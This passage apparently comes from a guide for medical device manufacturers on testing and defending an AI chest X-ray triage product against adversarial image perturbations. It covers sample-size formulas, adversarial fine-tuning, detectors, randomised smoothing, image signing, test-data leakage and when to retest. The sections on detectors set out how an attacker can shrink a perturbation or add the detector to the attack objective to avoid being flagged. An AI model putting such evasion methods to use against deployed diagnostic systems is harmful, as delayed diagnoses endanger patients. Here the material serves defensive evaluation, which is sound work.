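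Testing for false alarms requires a separate attack that raises the model's scores. Suppose the test also includes 800 patients without a pneumothorax, and the product flags 80 of them without an attack and 480 with perturbations made using the surrogate. Specificity falls from 90% to 40%. Someone who altered the X-rays of 50 healthy patients would add about 25 false alarms to the top of the list. If each takes two minutes to read, they could delay a patient with a collapsed lung by 50 minutes.

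### How many patients a five-point drop requires

The large drops in the worked test would be obvious with far fewer patients. A small drop, such as one from 92% to 87%, is harder to detect. The number of patients needed depends on how many answers change in each direction. If the attack hides a share $p_b$ of cases and reveals a share $p_c$, then $d = p_b - p_c$ is the drop and $s = p_b + p_c$ is the share of answers that change. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the tester needs

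$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

| Cases hidden | Cases revealed | Patients with a pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 7% | 2% | 281 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |

With 400 patients, the test has enough power if at most about one answer in eight changes. If the tester used different patients for the clean and attacked X-rays, each group would need 587. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 400 cases means searching about 20,000 X-rays, so it is worth using each case in every condition.

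To claim that the drop is smaller than five points, the manufacturer needs the upper end of the interval for the drop to be below five. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a larger drop. Shuffled noise meets the condition, with an upper end of 1.9 points, but the base-model attack does not, because the lower end of its interval is 9.7.

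## Making the adapted model harder to fool

A developer who finds that the triage product fails under attack usually can't retrain the public encoder from scratch. The developer can still change how the encoder is fine-tuned, add a filter or detector in front of it, or ask hospitals to protect the images better. Most of these measures have drawbacks, often lower accuracy on clean images. Published gains may also be overstated, because many researchers tested their defence only against attackers who did not know about it.

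### Adversarial fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights that give a small loss on the training images. Adversarial fine-tuning looks for weights that give a small loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the developer runs a few steps of PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. This training adds no separate component to the product, so a strong white-box attack on the final weights is already an adaptive attack.

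The three-pixel classifier shows why making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. With weights (2, −3, 1) and ε = 0.1, an attacker could lower its score by 0.6, twice its margin of 0.3. A classifier with weights (3, 0, 0) and a constant of −1.4 gives the same image a score of 0.4, which the attacker can lower only to 0.1, so it still reports the disease. This second classifier is harder to fool because it ignores two of the pixels. If those pixels help to diagnose other patients, it will make more mistakes on clean images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training usually reduces performance on clean images.

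The loss of clean accuracy can be severe when the developer starts from an ordinary public model. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned six such models on five sets of photographs. In a test of two of the models, training with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%. At 4/255, the smallest drop was 10%, and some models learned almost nothing. Early in training, the perturbations seemed to stop the models from learning the new task. At 4/255, one model began to learn everyday objects after about 10 passes through the data, but needed more than 30 for aircraft types.

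To fix this, they start with clean images and gradually raise ε to its target. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack, for a target ε of 4/255.

| Base model and task | Fixed ε | Gradually rising ε |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft types | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| CLIP, car models | 4.9% / 3.0% | 86.7% / 58.6% |
| Swin, everyday objects | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
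| ViT, dog breeds | 56.4% / 20.0% | 70.7% / 15.7% |

Models that had failed to learn did learn when ε was raised gradually. For dog breeds, the gradual schedule improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy at the full budget. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, and on that measure the gradual schedule scored higher for dog breeds too (41.6% against 36.9%). A developer of the triage product could try this schedule with a target of 2.55 grey levels, but the study included no fine-tuned medical models, so its figures don't predict how much accuracy an X-ray model would lose.

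*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning can also take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing PGD with single-step FGSM during training cut the time to a quarter and reduced robustness by an average of only 0.39% at ε = 4 and 1.39% at ε = 8. FGSM may therefore be good enough for training, although it is too weak for testing a product.

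### SafeMed-R1

The largest reported robustness gain for a medical system comes from *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025), which used LoRA to adapt Qwen3-VL-4B, a public vision-language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The data had about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of image, including X-rays, CT and retinal photographs. One version of the model answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first.

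| Version | Fine-tuning | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Ordinary | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Direct answer | Adversarial | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Reasoning first | Ordinary | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning first | Adversarial | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 56 and 59 percentage points and lowered average accuracy on clean images by less than 3 points. In the direct-answer version, clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.5% on optical coherence tomography, a type of eye scan, but rose from 92.2% to 92.8% on X-rays.

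The attack was probably too weak for the 84.5% figure to be a sound measure of robustness. During training, Pramana and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 and five PGD steps of 0.002, just enough for the attack to reach the edge of its budget. They applied it to the input embeddings, the numbers into which the model first converts its input, so the budget has no equivalent in grey levels. They do not state the budget or the number of steps used in the evaluation.

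The results of the undefended models also suggest that the attack was weak. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 59.5% under PGD. Even the ordinary fine-tuned models kept about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. A strong white-box attack should push accuracy well below chance because it steers the model towards wrong answers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu et al., 2019) reports that PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94% to 0%.

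Pramana and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning helps the model resist the attack, because the reasoning version did 2 points better. But PGD, a gradient attack, has trouble working through a chain of generated words, so the reasoning version may have been harder to attack with PGD without being more robust. They acknowledge that they did not test other families of attack or adaptive attacks on the reasoning. SafeMed-R1 is good evidence that adversarial training can help a LoRA-adapted medical model resist the kind of attack used in training. A manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would need to repeat the test with a stated pixel budget, more steps and an attack that uses no gradients.

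### Robustness as a LoRA patch

In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) tried a form of adversarial training on traffic-sign classifiers. They froze the finished classifier and trained small LoRA matrices on attacked images, which required 99.7% fewer trainable parameters than the fine-tuning they compared it with. For one vision transformer, this raised accuracy on AutoAttack images from 73.7% to 97.9% and on clean images from 97.7% to 99.0%.

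However, the team computed the perturbations on the unpatched classifier. The results show that the patch resists attacks prepared against the previous version, which is useful if an attacker has an old copy, but not what happens when an attacker has the patched weights. The undefended classifier also kept 73.7% of its answers right under AutoAttack, which is unusually high and suggests that the perturbations were small or the attack went wrong.

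A manufacturer that issues several patches should train each one on top of the last. Neddo and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 99.4% when they trained patches against five attacks in sequence, but dropped to 59.3% when they trained the five patches separately and averaged them.

### Whether a robust base stays robust

Ordinary fine-tuning could produce a robust model if the base model were already robust and fine-tuning preserved that robustness. This is plausible for a linear probe, which leaves the encoder unchanged. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which training a new output layer on frozen robust features preserved much of the robustness.

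*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable as linear probes on new tasks. Universal perturbations cut the accuracy of one encoder, MoCoV3, by 36% on ImageNet and 43% on the new tasks. A developer choosing between public encoders for a linear probe could therefore compare their robustness first. However, these encoders were not trained for robustness, so the correlation is weak evidence about encoders that were. The new output layer can also make the model fragile, because it may put large weights on features that a small perturbation can still change.

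A developer should not count on inheriting robustness once the encoder's weights change. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* states that high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning. This may be because the model picks up fragile features as it fits the new data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from that hypothesis and tracks the robustness of 231 models during fine-tuning with seven adaptation methods.

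A robust base model makes adversarial fine-tuning easier. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, three recent methods depend on having one. One of these methods, RoLi, first trains the output layer on attacked images while the encoder stays frozen, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole model. If the encoder isn't robust, the first stage fails badly because the frozen features are too fragile for any output layer to work. Nearly all widely used public models lack this robustness, so most developers cannot use these methods yet.

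Even a robust public base might help an attacker who uses it as a surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues leave open whether adversarial pre-training would raise or lower the success of transfer attacks. The manufacturer can find out for its own product by running both the transfer tests and the white-box test.

### Filters and added tokens

An adversarial perturbation often consists of fine, rapidly varying detail, so blurring the image may remove it. Wang and colleagues tested this with a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and discards fine detail. The filter largely restored the accuracy that the seven pathology encoders had lost to the group's universal perturbation.

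They then assumed that the attacker knows about the filter and includes it in the calculation, so that each gradient step favours changes that survive the blurring. The team computed the new pattern only on UNI2-h, but accuracy dropped substantially in all seven encoders with the filter switched on. This adaptive attack was easy to build because a low-pass filter has a usable gradient. A filter that rounds or randomises pixels would make the gradient harder to compute, but attackers have ways around that too.

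Wang and colleagues also object that the filter makes the image too blurred for diagnosis. They express the blur as a loss of numerical aperture, a measure of how much detail a microscope can resolve. The mildest filter reduced the effective value to 0.123 and the strongest to 0.025. For pixels of 0.5 micrometres and green light, the unfiltered value works out at about 0.275, so even the mildest filter more than halved the resolution. However, a product could filter only the copy that goes to the model and show the pathologist the original, so the adaptive attack is a stronger reason than the blur not to rely on filtering.

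*Robustness tokens* leave the image alone. They are extra trained inputs that a vision transformer processes together with the image patches, while all its original weights stay frozen. This would suit a developer who can't afford adversarial fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a separate set for each encoder and obtained these accuracies:

| Encoder | Under attack, no tokens | Under attack, with tokens |
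|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 48.7% | 9.96% |

The tokens made Prov-GigaPath far easier to fool, although the perturbation was computed on UNI2-h without tokens and so was not adapted to them. An ordinary validation study would have missed this, because clean accuracy hardly changed (97.4% to 97.3% for UNI2-h, and 96.4% to 97.2% for Prov-GigaPath). Wang and colleagues suspect that the added parameters introduced new weaknesses. The result is a good reason to include the transfer attacks when repeating the tests with a defence switched on.

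### Detectors

A detector is meant to recognise altered images so that the product can reject them. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to detect their universal perturbations. It flagged 99.66% of attacked pathology images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. A larger version flagged 99.78% of attacked images and 0.48% of clean ones.

With those error rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose an X-ray detector had the same error rates as the small network, and a hospital took 50,000 X-rays a year, including 10 that someone had altered. The detector would probably catch all 10 but would also raise about 655 false alarms, so staff would investigate about 66 alarms for each attack they found. Pathology is harder because a slide with 1,000 tiles would produce about 13 false alarms, so the hospital would need a rule for how many flagged tiles make a slide suspicious.

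Ma and colleagues reported even better detection in 2019. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and two other gradient-based attacks. The detectors used the features in the network's second-to-last layer or compared an image with ordinary images of the same class. On the X-rays, which showed either a pneumothorax or no finding, the two best detectors had AUCs of 0.993 or more against every attack. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised the other attacks perfectly.

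Their explanation is that medical images produce simple features in a small part of the network's feature map. An attack disturbs the features over a much wider area, including regions unrelated to the disease, so the attacked image stands out. However, the X-ray classifier was poor. It classified 94% of clean images correctly but had an AUC of only 0.61, probably because few of the images showed a pneumothorax and it mostly predicted "no finding". Attacks on a better classifier may not stand out as clearly.

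The larger problem is that none of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, long after the answer has changed. In the three-pixel example with an unchanged encoder, the full perturbation moved the features by 0.45 and the score from 0.4 to −0.6. A detector that flags any feature shift of more than 0.3 would catch it. If the attacker scales the same perturbation down to 45%, the features move by only 0.20, which the detector would not flag, but the score still drops to −0.05 and the product misses the disease.

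An attacker with both networks can do better with an adaptive attack, which adds the detector to the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

Here $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. This attack looks for features that make the product wrong while keeping $D$ low, such as features close to those of a real healthy X-ray, rather than any features that cause an error. Ma and colleagues themselves expect that future attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones. Bortsova and colleagues likewise warn that attackers can easily evade detectors based on the model's uncertainty or on explanations of its answers if they design the attack with the detector in mind.

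A detector can still help against a careless attacker or someone using a published universal pattern. But neither study tested a detector against an attacker who knows about it, so an AUC near 1 doesn't justify lowering the risk rating for a determined attacker.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training and detectors could still fail against an attack nobody has tried. *Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size, including adaptive ones. The product makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer.

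The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If $p_A$ is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, then no perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. $R$ limits the *Euclidean norm* of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. The product has only two answers, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

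Suppose the tester makes 1,000 copies of an X-ray with pixel values from 0 to 1, adds random noise with σ = 0.25 to each copy, and the model flags 970 of them. The true probability of a flag might be lower than 0.97, so the tester uses a lower limit, about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or 0.41.

The certified radius of 0.41 limits the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation, while the budget of 0.01 limits the change to each pixel. Changing every pixel of a 448 by 448 X-ray by ε gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 448ε, because the image has 448² pixels. The certified radius therefore covers a change of only 0.0009 to every pixel, or about 0.23 grey levels. The triage product's threat model allows 2.55 grey levels per pixel, which corresponds to a norm of 4.48.

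Using more noisy copies does not close this gap. Even if the model gave the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the lower limit on $p_A$ would be 0.99993 and the radius would be 3.81σ. To certify a norm of 4.48, σ would have to be about 1.18. The typical noise in each pixel would then exceed the whole range from black to white, and no model could find a pneumothorax in such an image. Larger images would need even more noise, because the norm for a given ε grows with the image's width.

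Even noise of σ = 0.25, about 64 grey levels, could easily hide the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. The developer would have to fine-tune the model on noisy X-rays and accept some loss of sensitivity. Certifying one X-ray with 100,000 noisy copies would also take about 83 minutes at 0.05 seconds per copy. In daily use, the product could classify each X-ray by a vote over 100 copies, which would take five seconds. The tester could compute certificates beforehand on test patients' X-rays, but the certificates would apply only to those images.

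The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so even a wrong answer can have a large radius. Pramana and colleagues present randomised smoothing as part of SafeMed-R1 but report no certified radii, and they describe its computational demands for realistic medical workloads as an open problem. For a full-size X-ray and a budget set per pixel, randomised smoothing is better suited to research than to a product.

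### Controls outside the model

Some controls work no matter how good the perturbation is, because they keep altered images from reaching the model or limit the harm if one does. If the scanner signs each image, the product can check the signature before scoring and reject any file in which even one pixel has changed. This check does not reduce the model's accuracy. An attacker who cannot alter the image before it is signed would have to steal the signing key or change the software that checks signatures.

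Signing images is difficult in practice because hospitals change them for legitimate reasons, such as compressing them for storage. Each system that changes an image would have to check the old signature and add its own. Images from other hospitals may have no signature, and rejecting them could delay care for urgent patients. The product could instead score an unsigned X-ray and mark it as unverified.

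Restricting network access reduces the number of people who can alter images or query the product. Bortsova and colleagues cite a finding that imaging systems have the most security problems of any connected medical devices, mainly because of user practices and outdated infrastructure. Separate accounts, limits on who can write to the archive and a cap on queries would help. These measures would do less against fraud, since the person who gains from it may be authorized to handle the images.

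An attacker may also act before there is a digital image. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone builds a faint pattern into a glass slide or cover slip, so the scanner records the perturbation together with the tissue. A signature would then certify an image that was already altered. They propose a procedure for finding the source when a detector raises an alarm:

1. Scan the patient's slide again. If the new image passes, someone probably altered the first one in the digital system.
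2. If it fails, scan a slide known to be clean. If that fails too, the scanner is the likely source, and otherwise the patient's slide is.

A hospital can't casually repeat a chest X-ray because another scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Instead, it can compare the product's file with the original on the scanner's workstation, if the original is still there.

#### Independent reading

A clinician who reads the image without knowing the model's answer may notice that the answer is wrong. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In this study, a generative model altered X-rays in ways meant to look like plausible radiographic variation, without restricting each pixel to a small change. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when they were checking only for a partly collapsed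 lung (atelectasis), and for 73.8% when they had several diseases to consider.

In the first task, an independent reader would usually have reached the same diagnosis as before and could have overruled the model. In the multi-disease task, the reading changed for about one image in four. Some of those images may no longer have shown the same disease, and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians sometimes read the same X-ray differently the second time. Perturbations of 2.55 grey levels should mislead readers less often.

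Radiologists' independence from the model is important, because a radiologist who sees "no pneumothorax" before looking at the image may search less carefully. The hospital could show the model's answer only after the radiologist has read the image, but the software would then save less time.

For the triage product, the harm is delay, and an independent reading six hours later does not undo it. Setting a maximum waiting time for unflagged X-rays would limit the harm, as would letting the referring doctor mark a case as urgent regardless of its score. The hospital should also record cases where the radiologist found a pneumothorax that the product missed. A cluster of these cases from one clinic or upload portal would be worth investigating.

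### Secrecy and non-standard components

Bortsova and colleagues also advise developers to make the product harder to imitate. Besides withholding design details, they suggest considering a custom architecture, random starting weights instead of a pre-trained model, and less reliance on public training data. They recommend this only alongside explicit defences, and only if it does not significantly reduce performance or slow development.

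That condition rules out the advice for many products. In the paper's experiments, giving up pre-training lowered the AUC on clean retinal photographs and X-rays, by as much as 0.27 for retinal photographs when the training set was small. The lower accuracy would affect every patient, while an attack may never happen. Pre-training helped both the model and the attacker most on retinal photographs, so developers of retinal models would gain the most security by giving it up but also lose the most accuracy. For the triage product, keeping the public encoder and adding adversarial fine-tuning and signed images looks like the better choice.

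Withholding the encoder's name from brochures and papers costs less and may slow an attacker down. The manufacturer still has to tell regulators about the base model, but can do so in confidence. Because the name is hard to keep secret, the manufacturer should not count withholding it as a defence in its risk analysis.

Too much secrecy would also make the product harder to check, so Bortsova and colleagues want developers to stay open about how they evaluated it. However, they would not advise publishing the attacks and settings used in a company's private robustness tests. A hospital that wants to run its own robustness test needs the encoder's name and version, which the manufacturer can provide under a confidentiality agreement.

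## Which validation evidence still counts, and when to repeat it

The manufacturer of the triage product probably already has a large validation file when it plans its robustness tests. Most of the evidence is sound, but little of it concerns deliberate attacks, and some may describe the public encoder instead of the product. The table sorts the file's usual contents.

| Evidence | Status | Reason |
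|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance on independent data | Valid for its original purpose | Measures accuracy on ordinary patients, whose images nobody altered |
| Reader study, in which radiologists work with and without the product | Valid for its original purpose | Shows how the product affects radiologists when its answers are as accurate as usual |
| Usability evaluation | Valid for its original purpose | Shows whether staff can operate the product and understand its flag |
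| Software verification | Valid for its original purpose | Shows that the code meets its specification, which it still does when a perturbed X-ray misleads the model |
| Natural-corruption tests | Valid only on the final adapted model | Fine-tuning can change how well a model copes with noise, blur or poor exposure |
| Calibration | Valid only on the final adapted model | Depends on the output layer and the fine-tuning data |
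| Out-of-distribution checks | Valid only on the final adapted model | Usually depend on the adapted encoder's features |
| Adversarial tests | Valid only on the final adapted model | Fine-tuning can weaken a perturbation or leave it fully effective |
| Certificates | Valid only on the final adapted model | Each covers one model, one noise level and one image |
| The base publisher's robustness scores | Not evidence of robustness | Come from different weights, a different output layer and usually a different task |
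| Random-noise tests | Not evidence of robustness to attack | Random changes almost never find the harmful direction that an attacker computes |
| Secrecy of the weights or training data | Not evidence of robustness | An attacker can build a surrogate from the same public base |
| A pass against one weak attack | Not evidence of robustness | A stronger attack may succeed within the same budget |

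Whether a result counts depends on the claim it is used to support. A noise test on the final product is good evidence that the product copes with a noisy detector, and is misleading only if the manufacturer cites it as evidence that the product resists attacks. The publisher's scores can help a developer choose between encoders, but they don't belong in the product's robustness claim.

### Why results for the base model do not carry over

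A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the condition is present. About 80% of X-rays that score about 0.8 for pneumothorax should show one. The public encoder produces no pneumothorax score, so there is nothing to calibrate until the developer adds an output layer.

Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the product is well calibrated on a test set in which 20% of patients have a pneumothorax. A score of 0.5 then means a 50% chance of pneumothorax, so that score is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. In a hospital where 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, the same score means odds of 4 × 0.02/0.98, or a probability of about 7.5%.

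Out-of-distribution checks flag images unlike those the product was built for, such as an X-ray of a child or a hand. Many measure how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary images. Fine-tuning changes these features, so the developer then has to reset the distance at which an image is flagged.

Published research rarely fills these gaps. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of adapted medical imaging models. Only 173 had confirmed independent external validation, and only 10 reported calibration or uncertainty.

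The review also reports that the same public encoder can perform very differently depending on how it is adapted. With RETFound, an encoder for retinal images, a frozen probe reached an AUC of 0.933 on one dataset, while partial fine-tuning reached 0.869. On a second, external dataset, the frozen probe reached 0.799 and partial fine-tuning 0.595. A manufacturer that cited the frozen version's results for a partly fine-tuned product would have overstated the product's performance.

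### Natural corruption and the fine-tuning method

The fine-tuning method may also affect how well a model tolerates poor-quality images. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues defined 40 types of natural corruption across eight kinds of medical image. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and compression. The other 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, including streaks from metal in CT and scatter, wrong exposure and grid patterns in X-rays.

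Each corruption had five levels of severity, set using the image similarity index SSIM. Altered images scored 0.90 to 0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50 to 0.59 at the most severe, a change far more visible than the perturbations in the triage product's threat model.

The comparison of fine-tuning methods used MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two segmentation models derived from SAM. The five methods were tuning only the decoder, tuning only the encoder, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training small added modules called adapters. The researchers measured *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together. Corruption lowered the mean IoU by 0.048 with LoRA, nearly double the 0.025 with full fine-tuning.

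Results for the two models look quite different when separated:

| Model | Type of corruption | Mean IoU loss, full fine-tuning | Mean IoU loss, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | General | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| MedSAM | Specific to the equipment | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D | General | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| SAM-Med2D | Specific to the equipment | 0.020 | 0.057 |

Most of the gap comes from SAM-Med2D. With MedSAM, LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning under general corruption on three of the five datasets (skin, brain and bowel images). The LoRA versions were also less accurate before corruption. On bowel polyps, for example, SAM-Med2D reached an IoU of 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for all the methods, and LoRA often needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have been undertrained.

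Cui and colleagues also used LoRA to train MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, to draw a box around a named structure. Its accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on corrupted ones. They did not fully fine-tune the same model for this task, so LoRA may not have caused the drop.

The corruption results don't measure resistance to attack, because the corruptions were designed without using any model's weights. Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a public encoder still work after LoRA fine-tuning. This happens because the encoder stays close to its base model. The corruption results have a different explanation, so the two findings don't support each other, even though LoRA does worse in both.

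For the triage product, the most useful result is that 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical equipment. A test limited to noise and blur would miss such faults. The segmentation datasets contained no chest X-rays, so the manufacturer has to measure the effect of scatter and exposure on its own product.

### When the base model has already seen the test images

All the accuracy figures in the file rely on the test images being new to the model. Even if a developer keeps its test patients out of its own training data, the publisher of the base model may have trained on their images.

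According to its model card, RAD-DINO's training data, for example, includes all 112,120 images in the public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Some of those are images that researchers set aside for testing, so a product built on RAD-DINO and tested on them is not being tested on new images.

If a base model's publisher trained the encoder on certain images, a device manufacturer has only a weak argument for using them as test data. The manufacturer could argue that the publisher's training doesn't count, because the December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance on change control plans defines test data as data "never shown to the algorithm during training" and training data as data that the device's manufacturer uses. But the purpose of separate test data is to estimate performance on new patients, and who showed the images to the encoder makes no difference to that estimate.

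#### How much overlap matters

RAD-DINO learned from images without diagnoses, so it cannot have memorised the correct diagnosis for each image, but it may still produce unusually good features for images it has seen. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that overlap between training and test data generally inflates performance, but can lower it when the labels differ between the two.

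Overlap between training and test images could also make the product look more robust than it is. If its scores for images seen in training lie further from the decision threshold, an attack has to shift them further to change the answer.

Pathology shows how common the problem can be. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked models that answer questions about slides. They calculated the share of test patients who also appear in the training data:

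$$\rho = \frac{|C_{\text{test}} \cap C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{test}}|}$$

Here $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the sets of patients in the two datasets. One widely used training set contained 100% of the patients in another benchmark's test set and 83.1% of those in its own test set.

Separating patients between the training and test sets is not always enough. In one benchmark, the two sets shared no patients, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the encoders' features reflect this. In both encoders that Zhang and colleagues examined, slides from different patients at the same hospital had more similar features than slides from different hospitals. A model can use such differences as a shortcut, so testing it at hospitals that supplied training data may overstate how well it would work elsewhere.

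Zhang and colleagues audited the data used to train the question-answering models but not the encoders' pre-training data, because publishers usually do not release it. The pre-training data is the most important part to audit for a device built on a public encoder.

#### Checking for overlap

The manufacturer can start by identifying which datasets the publisher used, and which parts of each. If the publisher provides a list of files, as Microsoft does for RAD-DINO, the manufacturer can compare it directly with the list of test files. It should match patients as well as files, since a different X-ray of the same patient also compromises the test.

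Patient identifiers are often missing. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) reports that 2,354 training images in one chest X-ray collection have none. The manufacturer can instead search for near-duplicates, using the same paper's method of shrinking each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels and looking for pairs with a correlation above 0.98. In a breast ultrasound collection, 20 of the 78 test images nearly duplicated a training or validation image, probably from the same patient. Only one of 681 colonoscopy test images did.

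Phuntsho and colleagues point out that exact matching with hashes misses resized, cropped or compressed images, while approximate matching by similarity search can pair images of different patients with similar anatomy. Chest X-rays all show the same structures in much the same position, so a person should check each suspected match.

Testing the model's behaviour for signs that it has seen an image is less promising. Xu (2026) tried two such detectors in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. They gave similar signals for the medical models and for BLIP-2, a general model that could not have had the same exposure to the test questions. Xu concludes that neither detector is reliable alone, and also advises treating the public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, as contaminated for tests of the text. Cui and colleagues used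 OmniMedVQA for their question-answering results, so their question-answering accuracies on clean images may be too high. Their segmentation results do not depend on it.

#### If the publisher does not disclose the data

If the manufacturer has no list of the training images, it should test on X-rays that the publisher could not have had. The best choice is images taken after the encoder's release, at hospitals that have never shared them. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a similar design for Prov-GigaPath, the pathology encoder. Its developers tested an adapted version on 403 patients whose samples dated from after March 2023, when the encoder's pre-training data ended.

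Private images from before the release are weaker evidence, because a hospital may have supplied them to the publisher under a research agreement. The manufacturer can ask the hospital whether it did, or run a *silent trial*, in which the product scores new patients as they arrive but nobody sees or acts on the scores.

If the manufacturer has to use a public test set, it should report the set's overlap with the training data as unknown. Phuntsho and colleagues advise against calling unresolved overlap proven contamination, but the manufacturer shouldn't call the test independent either. Also testing on a small set of new private images would at least show whether performance drops on unfamiliar patients.

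### What calls for a retest

Even a clean test applies only to the version the manufacturer tested. Phuntsho and colleagues argue that validation has to follow the whole deployed system, including the preprocessing and the threshold, through each change. They also warn that the share of parameters that changed does not determine how much to retest. A small file of new LoRA matrices can alter every answer the product gives.

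| Change | What to repeat | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Overlap check, clinical performance, calibration, out-of-distribution, natural-corruption and all adversarial tests, with new surrogates | Usability evaluation, if staff see the same screen |
| New adapter, or retraining on the same base | The same tests, except the overlap check on the publisher's data | Perturbations computed on the unmodified base, which the tester applies to the new model |
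| Changed preprocessing | Clinical performance, calibration, natural-corruption and adversarial tests, starting from the original image files | Surrogate weights, if they still suit the new input |
| Changed threshold | Sensitivity and specificity in every condition | Saved scores, if the attacks continued after the answer changed |
| Newly published attack on the base | That attack on the base, the surrogates and the product, including any detector or filter | All clinical evidence, because the product has not changed |
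| Leak of the device's weights | The white-box test, if the earlier one was weak or out of date | All clinical evidence |

The tester should save raw scores because the threshold may change. If an attack stopped as soon as a score fell to 0.49, it succeeded at a threshold of 0.5, but the tester can't tell whether it could have reached 0.3. If the attack kept lowering the score, the tester can use the saved scores to check both thresholds.

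Researchers publish attacks too often for a manufacturer to repeat its tests for each paper. A new attack is worth running when it targets the product's base model or a close relative and needs no more access than the threat model allows. The manufacturer should try it at the threat model's budget even if the researchers used a larger one. A published file with a ready-made universal pattern deserves a quick response, because using it requires almost no skill.

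### Could a change of base fit a change control plan?

Some of these changes also need FDA's permission, because a US manufacturer must generally make a new submission before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the manufacturer obtain that permission in advance. FDA's current final guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled devices is dated 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review, and replaced a December 2024 edition.

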